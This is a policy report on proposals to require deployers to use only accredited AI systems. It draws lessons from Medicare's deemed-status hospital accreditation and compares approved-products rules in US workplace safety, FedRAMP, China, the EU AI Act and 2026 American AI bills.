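# Requiring Deployers to Use Only Accredited AI Systems: Proposals and the Record of Deemed-Status Accreditation

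## How deemed status works and how AI rules could copy it

An accredited-only rule is a law, contract term or funding condition that requires an organisation to use only AI systems that a recognised outside body has examined and approved. Such a rule could apply to public agencies, hospitals or banks. American health care has had a related arrangement, called deemed status, since 1965. When a private accreditor approves a hospital, the federal government treats it as meeting federal health and safety conditions. The hospital can then receive payment from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities.

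Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI system that reads chest scans and flags possible tumours. An accredited-only rule would limit its radiologists and purchasing staff to a list of systems, whereas without the rule they could choose any product lawfully on the market. An accreditor would have examined each system on the list against a written standard, and a government office would have decided beforehand that this accreditor's approval counts. The hospital could not use an unlisted system, even if its radiologists preferred it and it did best in the hospital's own trial.

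Deemed status approves the organisation that delivers care, whereas most accredited-only proposals would approve an AI product that one company builds and many others use. Much of the experience with hospitals is still relevant, because in both cases the government relies on a private examiner's judgement.

### Roles and terms

The government writes the requirements and decides which accreditors to recognise. The accreditor, usually a private body, examines an organisation or a product and approves or refuses it. Medicare accreditors examine hospitals, hospices and other facilities, while AI accreditors would usually examine the developer, the company that builds the system. The AI rule would bind the deployer, who puts the system to use, or the procurer, who buys it, rather than the developer. In the chest-scan case, the hospital is both deployer and procurer.

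Different fields use the same words for different acts. Recognition is the government's approval of an accreditor, and without it the accreditor's decisions have no legal effect. In health care, accreditation is the accreditor's approval of an organisation. Certification usually means approval of a product, but a "certified" provider in Medicare is a facility that has qualified for the programme. In product testing, "accreditation" often means approval of the testing laboratory, which is closer to what Medicare does when it recognises an accreditor. Recent American AI laws and bills use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for a private body that a state recognises to assess AI developers or systems. "Accredited AI" may therefore mean that someone examined the system, its developer, or only the laboratory that tested it.

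### The procedure, step by step

Medicare pays a hospital only if the hospital meets the conditions of participation, which are federal health and safety requirements covering matters such as nursing, infection control, patients' rights and building safety. A hospital can show that it meets them through an inspection by a state agency working under contract to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. Or it can seek accreditation from a private body that CMS has recognised. In a memorandum to state agencies and accreditors, CMS (2026) calls accreditation "voluntary" and not a requirement for taking part in Medicare.

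Most hospitals choose an accreditor, although it charges a fee and the state's initial inspection is free. The National Health Policy Forum's *Hospital Oversight in Medicare*, a policy brief from about 2005, lists some of the reasons. A hospital needed accreditation from the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, to train resident doctors. Many states accepted accreditation for their own licences, and some hospitals thought it helped them borrow. Rural hospitals that went without accreditation mostly cited cost. At the time, the Joint Commission charged a small hospital $6,250 for three years and a large one $26,000 on average.

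Waiting times also push facilities towards accreditors. State agencies must put nursing home inspections and complaint investigations ahead of first inspections of facilities that could use an accreditor instead. According to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), new facilities have therefore increasingly used accreditors to get into Medicare faster. Using an accreditor is legally optional, but a clinic that cannot bill Medicare until it is inspected may have less choice in practice.

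An accreditor needs government recognition before its approvals count. The Social Security Administration's *Effect of Accreditation* reproduces the statute, which requires the government to consider the accreditor's requirements, inspection procedures, resources, follow-up with failing facilities, and ability to supply the data needed to check its work. CMS publishes the application within 60 days, gives the public at least 30 days to comment, and must decide within 210 days. Recognition lasts at most six years, and CMS can grant it conditionally. The accreditor must get CMS's approval before changing its standards or inspection process.

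Between fiscal years 2011 and 2021, CMS completed 65 reviews of accreditors' initial and renewal applications and refused none. Accreditors withdrew four applications, and eight were incomplete. The lack of refusals may mean that weak applicants drop out or fix their programmes before a decision, but it may also mean that the process is undemanding.

Accreditors base their decision on a survey, which is an on-site inspection. Surveyors watch how staff treat patients, read medical and administrative records, check staff qualifications and emergency plans, and inspect the building, including its fire safety. According to the National Health Policy Forum, the Joint Commission's surveyors have also followed selected patients from department to department since 2004. The accreditor must survey the facility again within 36 months, without warning. But CMS found that some accreditors gave facilities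 notice or let them pick periods in which no survey would take place.

Surveyors then grade what they find. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts* (2026), a rule that takes effect in June 2027, sets out three levels:

- A standard-level deficiency is a breach of one or more parts of a condition that is too mild to put the facility out of compliance with the whole.
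- A condition-level deficiency substantially limits the facility's capacity to give adequate care, or harms patients' health and safety. It can cost the facility its place in Medicare.
- Immediate jeopardy is a condition-level failure that has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury or death.

In *Medicare* (2004), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives failure to enforce infection control policies as an example of a serious deficiency. Grading deficiencies requires judgement, and the grade matters a great deal. CMS has found survey reports in which the accreditor cited a problem at a lower level than its own surveyors' notes supported.

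If an accreditor finds a condition-level deficiency in a facility's first survey, it must refuse accreditation. The facility then writes a plan of correction, carries it out and undergoes a second survey. Facilities that are already accredited usually get time to correct the deficiency. In 2005 the Joint Commission allowed 45 days. Across all types of facility, accreditors reported 295 denials and 7,156 initial and renewal surveys in fiscal year 2021. Accreditation lasts up to three years.

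The legal effect is almost automatic. Once the government has recognised an accreditor, under the statute it "shall treat" a provider with that accreditation "as meeting those conditions". Until 1996, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Effect of accreditation*, the statute let the government decide how far to accept approval from accreditors other than the Joint Commission, using "may" instead of "shall". The statute still uses "may" for nursing homes, and CMS recognises no accreditor for them.

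The public learns little about the inspection behind the approval because the statute forbids the government to disclose an accreditor's survey, with exceptions for home health agencies, hospices and enforcement cases. If an AI law copied that clause, the hospital buying the chest-scan system would learn that the system had passed but not where it had nearly failed.

The government can still override an accreditor's approval. CMS can send state inspectors into an accredited hospital after a complaint or, in a validation survey, to check the accreditor's work. If they find significant deficiencies, the hospital loses its deemed status and the state supervises it until it is back in compliance. According to the National Health Policy Forum, hospitals around 2005 had 23 days to fix failures that put patients at immediate risk and up to 90 days to fix lesser ones. A hospital that missed the deadline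 faced removal from Medicare.

A facility can also lose either accreditation or Medicare participation and keep the other. The Joint Commission withdrew its accreditation from the King-Drew hospital in Los Angeles in early 2005, but CMS had not removed the hospital from Medicare when the Forum published its brief. CMS also reports that some facilities it expelled from Medicare kept their accreditation. The 2026 rule requires accreditors to withdraw accreditation in such cases.

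### Scale and history

Nine accreditors now hold recognition for Medicare facilities. They survey more than 9,000 providers a year, according to a fact sheet on the new rule (CMS, 2026). A press release from the same day (CMS, 2026) gives that figure for all the providers they oversee, which is probably a mistake. CMS's report to Congress lists 15,143 facilities with deemed status in fiscal year 2021, about a third of the 44,975 that could have used an accreditor. The share was 82% among hospitals but only 5% among dialysis centres, which gained the option in 2018. The Joint Commission accredited 2,922 of the hospitals with deemed status, and the other three hospital accreditors had fewer than 600 between them.

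Private accreditation of hospitals is older than Medicare. The American College of Surgeons set five minimum requirements in 1918, and in 1951 it joined with associations of doctors and hospitals to found what became the Joint Commission. By 1965, when Congress created Medicare, the Commission accredited about 60% of the country's hospitals. Because the new programme needed many hospitals quickly, Congress wrote the Joint Commission into the statute by name, and the Commission's standards became the first conditions of participation.

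At first, the government could not overrule the Joint Commission. Critics called some of the Commission's standards too low and its surveys too infrequent, and lawsuits challenged the delegation of authority to it. In 1972 Congress gave the government power to set higher standards, inspect a random sample of accredited hospitals, investigate complaints and withdraw deemed status from a failing hospital. These powers did not affect the Commission's own status as an accreditor. As late as 2004, GAO found that CMS could not restrict or remove the Commission's authority over hospitals, or even put its programme on probation, although it could do so with other accreditors.

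Congress ended the Joint Commission's special position on July 15, 2008, when it overrode President Bush's veto of a wider Medicare bill, as AORN's *Joint Commission Must Reapply for Hospital Deeming Authority* reported at the time. After a 24-month transition, the Commission would need to have applied for and received recognition like any other accreditor. It applied in 2009, and its first such recognition took effect on July 15, 2010.

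That review showed how far the private standards had moved from the public ones since 1965, when the two were equivalent. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Approval of the Application by the Joint Commission* (2009) lists more than thirty changes that the Commission made to match the Medicare requirements. For example, the Commission added rules that each hospital have an infection control officer and retain a pharmacist. Hospitals may well have had both already, but for years the government had treated the Commission's approval as proof of compliance with requirements that the Commission's standards did not fully state. The 2026 rule goes further and makes accreditors adopt the language of the Medicare conditions as their minimum.

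Legislators drafting AI rules could start quickly by borrowing a private body's standard, and a new AI regulator short of staff would have the same reason to do so that Medicare had. Naming that body in the statute is much harder to undo, and in Medicare's case undoing it took Congress 43 years.

### Mapping the roles onto AI

| Function | Medicare deemed status | Accredited-only rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
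| Writes the requirements | CMS | A legislature, regulator or large buyer |
| Recognises accreditors | CMS, for up to six years | A state or federal office |
| Examines | One of nine private accreditors | A private accreditor, such as an IVO |
| Undergoes the examination | The hospital | The developer, usually for one system |
| Pays for it | The hospital | Most likely the developer |
| Is bound by the rule | The hospital | The deployer or procurer |
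| Route without an accreditor | Inspection by a state agency | None, in the strict form |
| Checks the accreditor | State inspectors and CMS | Public examiners, if the government has any |

In Medicare, a hospital that fails a survey can repair the fault itself, and it loses money until it does. An AI rule would split these roles between the developer and the deployer. If an accreditor withdraws its approval of the chest-scan system, the developer has to write the plan of correction, while every hospital using the system has to stop or obtain a grace period. Medicare's deadlines of 23 and 90 days give a failing hospital time to improve its own work, but a deployer could only wait or switch to another product.

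When surveyors overlook a fault in one hospital's infection control, the harm stays in that hospital, whereas a fault that an accreditor overlooks in a widely sold AI system would reach every buyer. But one thorough examination could also serve thousands of deployers, which is much of the appeal of approving products.

A product examination also omits how staff work on site, which a hospital survey covers. The scan reader may do well in the accreditor's tests but badly on one hospital's older scanners, or the hospital's radiologists may ignore its warnings. The closest copy of deemed status would therefore accredit the deployer. An accreditor would visit the hospital and examine how it selects, checks and supervises its AI systems. A law could require approval of both the product and the deployer, which would mean two sets of fees.

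The lack of a public alternative to private accreditation may matter most. State agencies still inspect about two-thirds of the facilities that could use an accreditor, so they have experienced inspectors whom CMS can send to check accreditors' work. If an AI rule made private accreditation the only way to qualify, the government would have no such workforce. It would have to hire examiners solely to check the accreditors or accept their findings unchecked.

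Accreditation is optional for hospitals, and so, formally, is participation in Medicare, but few hospitals could do without the money. GAO counted nearly 7.4 million Medicare patients who received inpatient care in fiscal year 2002. An AI rule tied to public funding would likewise be formally optional but close to compulsory for anyone who depends on the funds. CMS notes that Medicare suppliers of advanced diagnostic imaging and of medical equipment must be accredited, with no option of a state inspection instead. In that respect they are a closer precedent for an accredited-only rule than hospitals are, although in both cases the accreditor approves the organization rather than its equipment.

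Five disputed questions affect whether such a rule would work for AI. The first is whether accreditors find serious faults. State inspectors have often cited deficiencies that the accreditor missed, a gap that CMS tracks as a disparity rate. The second is whether accreditors go easy on those who pay them, a concern that contributed to CMS's 2026 limits on their consulting work. The third is whether accredited organisations get better results than others. The fourth is whether a certificate remains accurate when a developer keeps changing its AI system. The fifth is how a mandate affects the market, both for developers who must pay for approval and for deployers who must choose from the list.

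## Existing approved-products-only laws and the new AI bills

Most product-approval laws bind the seller. In the United States, a company generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before it can market software that flags tumours on chest scans, but the hospital that buys the software needs no approval of its own. Laws that bind the user, as an accredited-only rule would, are rarer. American employers, US federal agencies and Chinese internet companies already face such laws, and public authorities in the European Union will face them from December 2027.

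The AI measures that American legislators produced in 2026 are weaker than the existing approved-products-only laws. They mostly set rules for examiners and developers, and their verification provisions let deployers choose any system.

### Where the law already forbids unapproved products

The rule closest to the accredited-only model covers electrical equipment at work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, allows employers to use only "approved" electrical equipment. Normally this means that a nationally recognised testing laboratory, a private body such as UL, has tested the product and listed it as safe. OSHA recognises each laboratory for particular test standards and requires it to be independent of the manufacturers whose products it tests. The manufacturer arranges and pays for the test, but an inspector who finds unlisted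 equipment in use can cite the employer and require a correction. In 2025 the maximum penalty was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one.

OSHA's rule has two exceptions that an AI law would probably also need. If no recognised laboratory tests a kind of equipment, a government authority can inspect it instead. If a manufacturer builds equipment for a particular customer, the manufacturer can itself determine that it is safe, provided the employer keeps the test data for inspectors. A hospital that adapts a general-purpose AI model to its own records has something close to custom-made equipment, and a strict AI rule without a similar exception would bar such systems. But customising AI is so common that a generous exception could exempt much of the market.

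Federal agencies face a comparable limit when they buy cloud services, which are software and computing that a company supplies over the internet from its own machines. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets the security requirements. An independent assessor, usually a private firm, tests the service, and a government official then decides whether to authorise it. Under a 2022 statute, other agencies must presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate. This presumption resembles the almost automatic effect of hospital accreditation, except that the private assessor only reports its findings and the government makes the decision.

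Enforcement against agencies has been weak. An agency that uses an unauthorised service pays no fine, although its inspector general or the White House budget office may object. In December 2019 GAO reported that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use FedRAMP and together used 247 cloud services without its authorisation. The company selling the service faces a greater risk, since it may be unable to sell to agencies at all.

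FedRAMP already restricts which AI systems federal employees can use, because agencies get most commercial chatbots as cloud services. But it examines security, such as access controls and encryption, and not accuracy or bias, so a deployer that wants assurance about those has to get it elsewhere.

China applies a similar idea to companies that build on someone else's model. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. In February 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document for these assessments. It requires a provider that builds on another company's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt) to use one that the model's developer has already filed. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator,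 runs the system with its local offices. It reported 302 filed services by the end of 2024, and another 105 applications that registered locally that year because they drew directly on a filed model.

The provider of the public-facing service is therefore bound as a user of the model. If it breaks the rules, the authorities can warn it, order corrections and suspend the service. The Chinese government does the approval itself, so there are no private accreditors whose fees or leniency could cause problems. The system does not cover companies that use generative AI internally without offering it to the public. The requirement to use a filed model has a weaker legal basis than the duty to file, because it comes from a technical document and not from the 2023 regulation. A recommended national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025, so the document's 2024 wording may no longer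 apply.

### The European rule on unregistered systems

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit ban on use. Article 26(8) covers public authorities and EU institutions that deploy high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must check whether the system they plan to use appears in an EU database. If it doesn't, they "shall not use that system" and must inform the provider or distributor.

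The provider, usually the developer, enters the system in the database itself, and for most of these uses it also checks its own compliance. The act requires an outside assessment only in limited cases, such as some biometric systems. If a public employment office finds software for ranking job applicants in the database, it knows that a company has identified itself and declared that the product meets the act's requirements, but not that anyone outside the company has tested it. Article 26(8) therefore combines a strict prohibition with a weak form of approval. A legislature could turn the article into an accredited-only rule by making an outside examination a condition of registration.

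The duty has not started to apply. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the act. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*. The amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) do not change Article 26 or Article 49, which covers registration.

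The database check probably would not apply to the chest-scan system, even in a public hospital, because the registration duty covers the stand-alone uses listed in the act, not medical devices. Under the Omnibus, the system's manufacturer instead follows the assessment procedure in medical-device law, which would include the AI Act's requirements. For diagnostic software, that procedure usually involves an outside body, but it binds the manufacturer rather than the hospital.

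Penalties for public authorities are also uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* lists breaches of Article 26 among the offences that can lead to a fine. But under a clause reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined, so a city government in one country could be fined for a breach that goes unfined in another.

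### Payment and purchasing rules

Medicare pushes deployers of health-record software towards approved products without banning the others. Private bodies authorised by the federal office for health information technology certify that products meet federal criteria. A hospital may lawfully use uncertified software, but Medicare then cuts three-quarters of the annual increase in its inpatient payment rates. If the increase were 3%, a hospital with $100 million of affected payments would lose about $2.25 million a year. Doctors who bill Medicare directly and use uncertified software lose points in a scoring system that can reduce their payments by up to 9%. Both hospitals and doctors can apply for hardship exceptions.

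To avoid the Medicare payment cut, a hospital must use certified software and report how it uses it, for instance to prescribe electronically or to exchange records with other providers. A single programme therefore regulates both the product and the deployer's conduct. An AI funding rule could do the same by paying in full only when a hospital uses an accredited scan reader and reports how often radiologists override it.

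Purchasing rules can be even less strict. Federal agencies must generally buy products that carry the Energy Star label for low energy use or meet similar federal efficiency criteria. An agency can buy other products if its head finds in writing that no qualifying product is available or cost-effective. Recognised private bodies certify the products, as they would under most accredited-only proposals.

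### California's voluntary system

California's SB 813 is the best-known American law on independent verification of AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law's framework "voluntary".

That description fits the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces. Under section 8898.4, the chapter does not require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system. It also creates no liability solely for failing to meet a standard, and it is not a state endorsement of any AI system.

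Most of the law deals with the IVOs. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how organisations apply for designation as IVOs, what criteria they must meet and when the agency can suspend them. It must consider their technical staff, methods and independence from the companies they assess. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Designated IVOs then report each year on their standards, methods, governance and funding.

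Under SB 813, if a lawsuit claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that someone audited the system under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause covers defendants who use AI as well as those who develop it. If a patient sued a hospital over a tumour that its AI scan reader had missed, the hospital could point to the audit, but the patient could still argue that the hospital had been careless. The clause does not settle whether a court may count the lack of an audit against a defendant. It also does not refer to the audit's result, so a jury might reasonably want to hear what the auditor found.

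Several accounts of SB 813 do not match the law California enacted. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the bill failed, and describes a version that would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. GovBuddy's summary mentions a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The enacted chapter contains neither the liability shield nor the commission.

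The enacted law would also be an incomplete basis for an accredited-only rule. It will produce designated IVOs but no official list of approved AI systems, and it does not define what counts as passing an assessment. A hospital or city that wanted to buy only approved systems would have to decide for itself which IVO reports were good enough. Section 8898.4 limits only what SB 813 itself requires, so buyers can still require an IVO assessment in their contracts, and the legislature can make one compulsory later.

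Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told CIO Dive that the California bills were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". According to the same article, OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments.

The companion law, AB 1405, contains a prohibition, but it applies to auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must follow rules on independence and give each client a signed report. The state can remove an auditor who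 breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. A developer may therefore go without an audit, but if it wants a covered one, it will have to use a registered auditor.

### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Connecticut's measure is temporary and more detailed about what verification involves. Section 47 of *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) sets up a pilot programme from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031, in which the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. The pilot replaces a similar one in another bill from the same session, according to the General Assembly's bill analysis (2026).

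An organisation that applies must name the harms it wants to prevent and, for each risk, propose:

- a definition of the acceptable level of risk;
- measurable indicators and targets for them;
- a method for checking whether verified models keep meeting those targets.

Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for the IVO model, describes this as a system in which the state sets safety goals and private bodies work out the technical criteria. But Section 47 also lets each applicant propose how much risk is acceptable, while the act itself names broad categories of harm, such as personal injury, property damage and loss of data privacy. The department exercises control mainly by approving or rejecting the proposal. Two approved IVOs could verify similar chest-scan systems against different limits for missed tumours, and a hospital would have to read both standards to compare the results.

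Participation is voluntary, and a company whose model is verified gets help in court that is in some ways narrower than California's. Evidence of verification is admissible only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only if the claim concerns a risk that the verification covered. If a verified AI system for reading scans missed a tumour, for example, the evidence would be admissible only if the IVO had examined that kind of diagnostic error, not just data privacy. The evidence is inadmissible in enforcement cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency. A company loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction that the IVO required.

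Fathom also expects verified products to gain a "trusted seal of approval". Section 47 does not prescribe a seal, so the value of any seal would depend on whether buyers recognised and trusted the IVO that verified the product.

The pilot may produce few verified models, and so little evidence, before the state evaluates it. The department must evaluate the programme and recommend legislation by the end of 2028, 15 months after the pilot begins. The evaluation will cover how many companies took part and whether the programme reached its own safety targets. In those 15 months the department has to approve IVOs, and the IVOs have to recruit developers and examine their models. The act provides no dedicated money, since the department must run the pilot "within available appropriations".

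Virginia's legislators considered licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs) but settled for a study. The original version of the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would have had the state's information technology agency license each IVO for particular risks and, if the IVO wished, particular markets, such as medical AI. It would not have required developers or deployers to seek verification, and it would have given verified systems no special treatment in court.

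The enacted text, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), instead directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which advises the legislature, to examine whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission had to consider the risks of AI used in the state, whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what other states do and what a framework would cost. If it favoured a framework, it also had to assess whether a state agency could run a licensing system. Its report was due by 1 November 2026.

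### The FRONTIER Act

The strongest American proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make outside assessment compulsory, but only for the largest AI developers. Its sponsors introduced the bipartisan bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. It had gone no further by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

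The bill covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It has two main tiers of duties, based on a developer's finances over the previous 36 months. A "large" frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for an annual outside audit of whether it follows the plan. A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It must also retain an IVO, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the plan and the developer's safeguards are good enough.

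The duty to engage an IVO would begin no earlier than a year after the department first licenses one with room for a very large developer as a client. If no suitable organisation came forward, very large developers would not have this duty. The IVO must report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommended corrections, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of that response. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

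A developer could keep selling a model after a bad report, though it would face publicity and government attention. The bill's penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply if a very large developer fails to retain an IVO, denies it access or skips a required report. They do not apply if the developer disagrees with the IVO and leaves its recommended corrections undone.

The verification provisions place no duty on deployers either. A hospital could use a model whose developer had received a highly critical report, and would not have to check whether a report existed. The hospital would also learn little from the assessment about the model's ordinary performance. The bill limits catastrophic risk to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and that arise in particular ways, such as help with making a weapon, an autonomous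 cyberattack or a loss of control. An IVO could find a developer's safeguards excellent without testing whether its model reads chest scans accurately.

An emergency order could still affect users. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, including for particular groups or uses. An order binds the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. It is unclear whether an ordinary customer would be in that last group. But a customer who reached the model through the developer's servers would lose access if the developer had to shut it off.

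The bill also has a registration rule similar to the European one, except that the duty falls on the developer. A large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. The penalty for violations would be $10,000 a day. The statement would identify the company, its owners and its contacts. Like an entry in the EU database, it would not show that anyone had examined the model.

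### Degrees of compulsion

These measures differ in the consequences for a deployer that chooses an unapproved product. A ban makes the choice unlawful. Under a funding condition, the deployer may choose it but loses money, and under a procurement preference it must give a reason. With legal credit, approval helps in court or before a regulator, while a label only informs buyers. Deemed status gives much more credit than California's law, under which an audit is only one fact among many.

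A measure can be legally strict without requiring a demanding examination. Article 26(8) is a ban, but it requires only registration, while Connecticut's much weaker measure could involve detailed testing. The table below omits AB 1405, Virginia's study and the FRONTIER Act's IVO duty because none of them gives deployers an advantage for choosing an approved system.

| Strength | Effect on the deployer | Outside AI | Applied to AI |
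|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Must not use an unapproved product | Electrical equipment in American workplaces; FedRAMP for federal agencies | China's 2024 filed-model requirement; the EU's ban on unregistered systems in public bodies, from December 2027 |
| Funding condition | May use it, but receives less public money | Certified health-record software in Medicare | None of the American measures |
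| Procurement preference | May buy it with a written justification | Energy Star purchasing by federal agencies | None of the American measures |
| Legal credit | May use it, but forgoes a legal advantage | Deemed status for accredited hospitals | California's SB 813; Connecticut's pilot |
| Label | May give approval as much weight as it likes | Energy Star for private buyers | The seal that Fathom expects from Connecticut's pilot |

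## The case for requiring accredited AI

None of the American AI measures of 2026 would stop a hospital from using a system that nobody outside the developer has examined. Several scholars, auditors and campaigners want stronger rules, but they disagree about whom the rules should cover, and few propose requiring deployers to use only accredited systems.

Saparning's *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) comes closest to proposing such a requirement. Under its licence to operate, nobody could lawfully run a high-risk AI system without a certificate for that particular use. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) recommends that governments make certification compulsory for high-risk uses and favour certified systems in their own purchasing. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that development and philanthropic funders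 make independent evaluation a condition of funding AI projects in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, want compulsory oversight instead. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes requiring companies that build AI, and the banks, employers and others that deploy it, to buy supervision from a licensed private regulator. Deployers would not have to choose their systems from an approved list. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, concentrates on developers. He founded an institute in January 2026 to promote outside audits of the most advanced models (Fortune, 2026).

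Others, including Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, would keep certification legally voluntary and expect buyers to insist on it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Fathom propose systems that developers need not join. But Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, add in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that procurement rules "can condition purchases on verification".

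These people's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they have influenced one another and some of them have a stake in the outcome. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal, and he names Hadfield and Clark's work as a main inspiration. The Certification Working Group included Hadfield, Galdon Clavell and staff of firms that sell AI auditing and insurance-backed warranties. Clark's company would be regulated.

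### What buyers cannot see for themselves

The main argument for a list of approved systems concerns information:

1. A buyer usually cannot tell whether an AI system is safe and accurate.
2. Developers of good and bad systems make the same claims, so buyers discount all of them.
3. A developer that tests carefully therefore cannot charge more for it, and has less reason to do it.
4. An outside examiner could tell the systems apart and publish the result.
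5. Even then, some buyers would choose on price, and the people harmed by a bad system are often not the ones who chose it.
6. The law should therefore limit deployers to systems that an examiner has approved.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues make the first four points, borrowing from the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. They add that a developer can hurt itself by disclosing its system's weaknesses, because this helps competitors and people who might sue it. They also cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, only 14% of whom rated their own ability to assess risk as good. The sample is small and covers investors rather than deployers, but a city agency is unlikely to assess risk better than a technology investor.

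The first four points support labelling accredited systems, but not requiring deployers to use them. The case for a requirement depends on the fifth point, and is strongest where the harm falls on patients, job applicants or benefit claimants, who have no say in the purchase. The argument holds only if accreditors can detect faults that buyers miss, and refuse approval when they find them. If they approve nearly every system, a list of accredited systems would do harm, because buyers would stop checking for themselves.

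A related argument is that requiring accredited AI would reduce wasted effort. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says that organisations deploying AI appear to manage it "largely from scratch", without shared standards. Serious testing can also be expensive. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, used $400,000 worth of tokens (the units in which AI companies charge for their models) to investigate a hack, and that OpenAI paid for them. A routine product test would presumably cost much less, but few deployers could afford anything close to $400,000.

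Suppose 100 cities each spend $50,000 testing the same product, including $30,000 on tests that would give the same results in any city. Together they spend $5 million. If one accreditor runs the common tests for $300,000 and each city spends only the remaining $20,000, the total falls to $2.3 million.

The saving depends on buyers trusting the accreditor's report enough not to repeat its work, so accreditors would have to publish their methods and results in detail. Medicare's secrecy about surveys would be a bad model. Cities could share test results without banning other products, so this argument supports having a common examiner more than it supports requiring accreditation.

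### Why bind the deployer

Regulators have trouble enforcing rules against AI developers in other countries. If a developer has released its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can download and run the model without the developer's involvement. But a hospital, bank or city agency has a local address, and usually a licence or a budget that the government can withhold. So a government that cannot make a foreign developer accept an examination can still keep the developer's model out of local hospitals.

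This is probably the best reason to bind deployers instead of developers, although the published proposals mostly leave it implicit. Saparning comes close by arguing that harm and liability arise where someone uses a system rather than where it is built. Hadfield and Clark concede that as open models spread, governments "will struggle to impose regulation on bad actors, foreign and domestic". A deployer rule would work on institutions that mostly obey the law, but it would not solve that problem, because a fraudster would not check whether a system was accredited.

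The requirement would also make unusual demands on accreditors. A foreign developer may refuse to apply, and a freely downloadable model may have no company willing to pay for its examination. Accreditors would then have to take applications from deployers and judge the model without its developer's records or cooperation.

Enforcing an accreditation requirement would also mean distinguishing the approved model from altered copies. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards. Comparing a copy's digital fingerprint with that of the approved file would reveal the change. But the fingerprint would also change if a hospital adapted the model for good reasons, and the hospital might then need a new approval.

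### Why use private examiners

AI changes faster than legislatures act, and governments struggle to recruit engineers whom AI companies also want. Private bodies can pay more and can revise a test without waiting for a new law. The government should therefore decide what level of safety it wants and leave the testing methods to those bodies. Hadfield and Clark also argue that testing AI will require new technology, and that developing it is "just not what the public sector is good at".

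Their own account of China suggests that this claim is too strong. Within about six months of the 2023 rules on generative AI, a public standards committee in China had set numerical tests. For example, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. It is unknown whether such tests make models safer.

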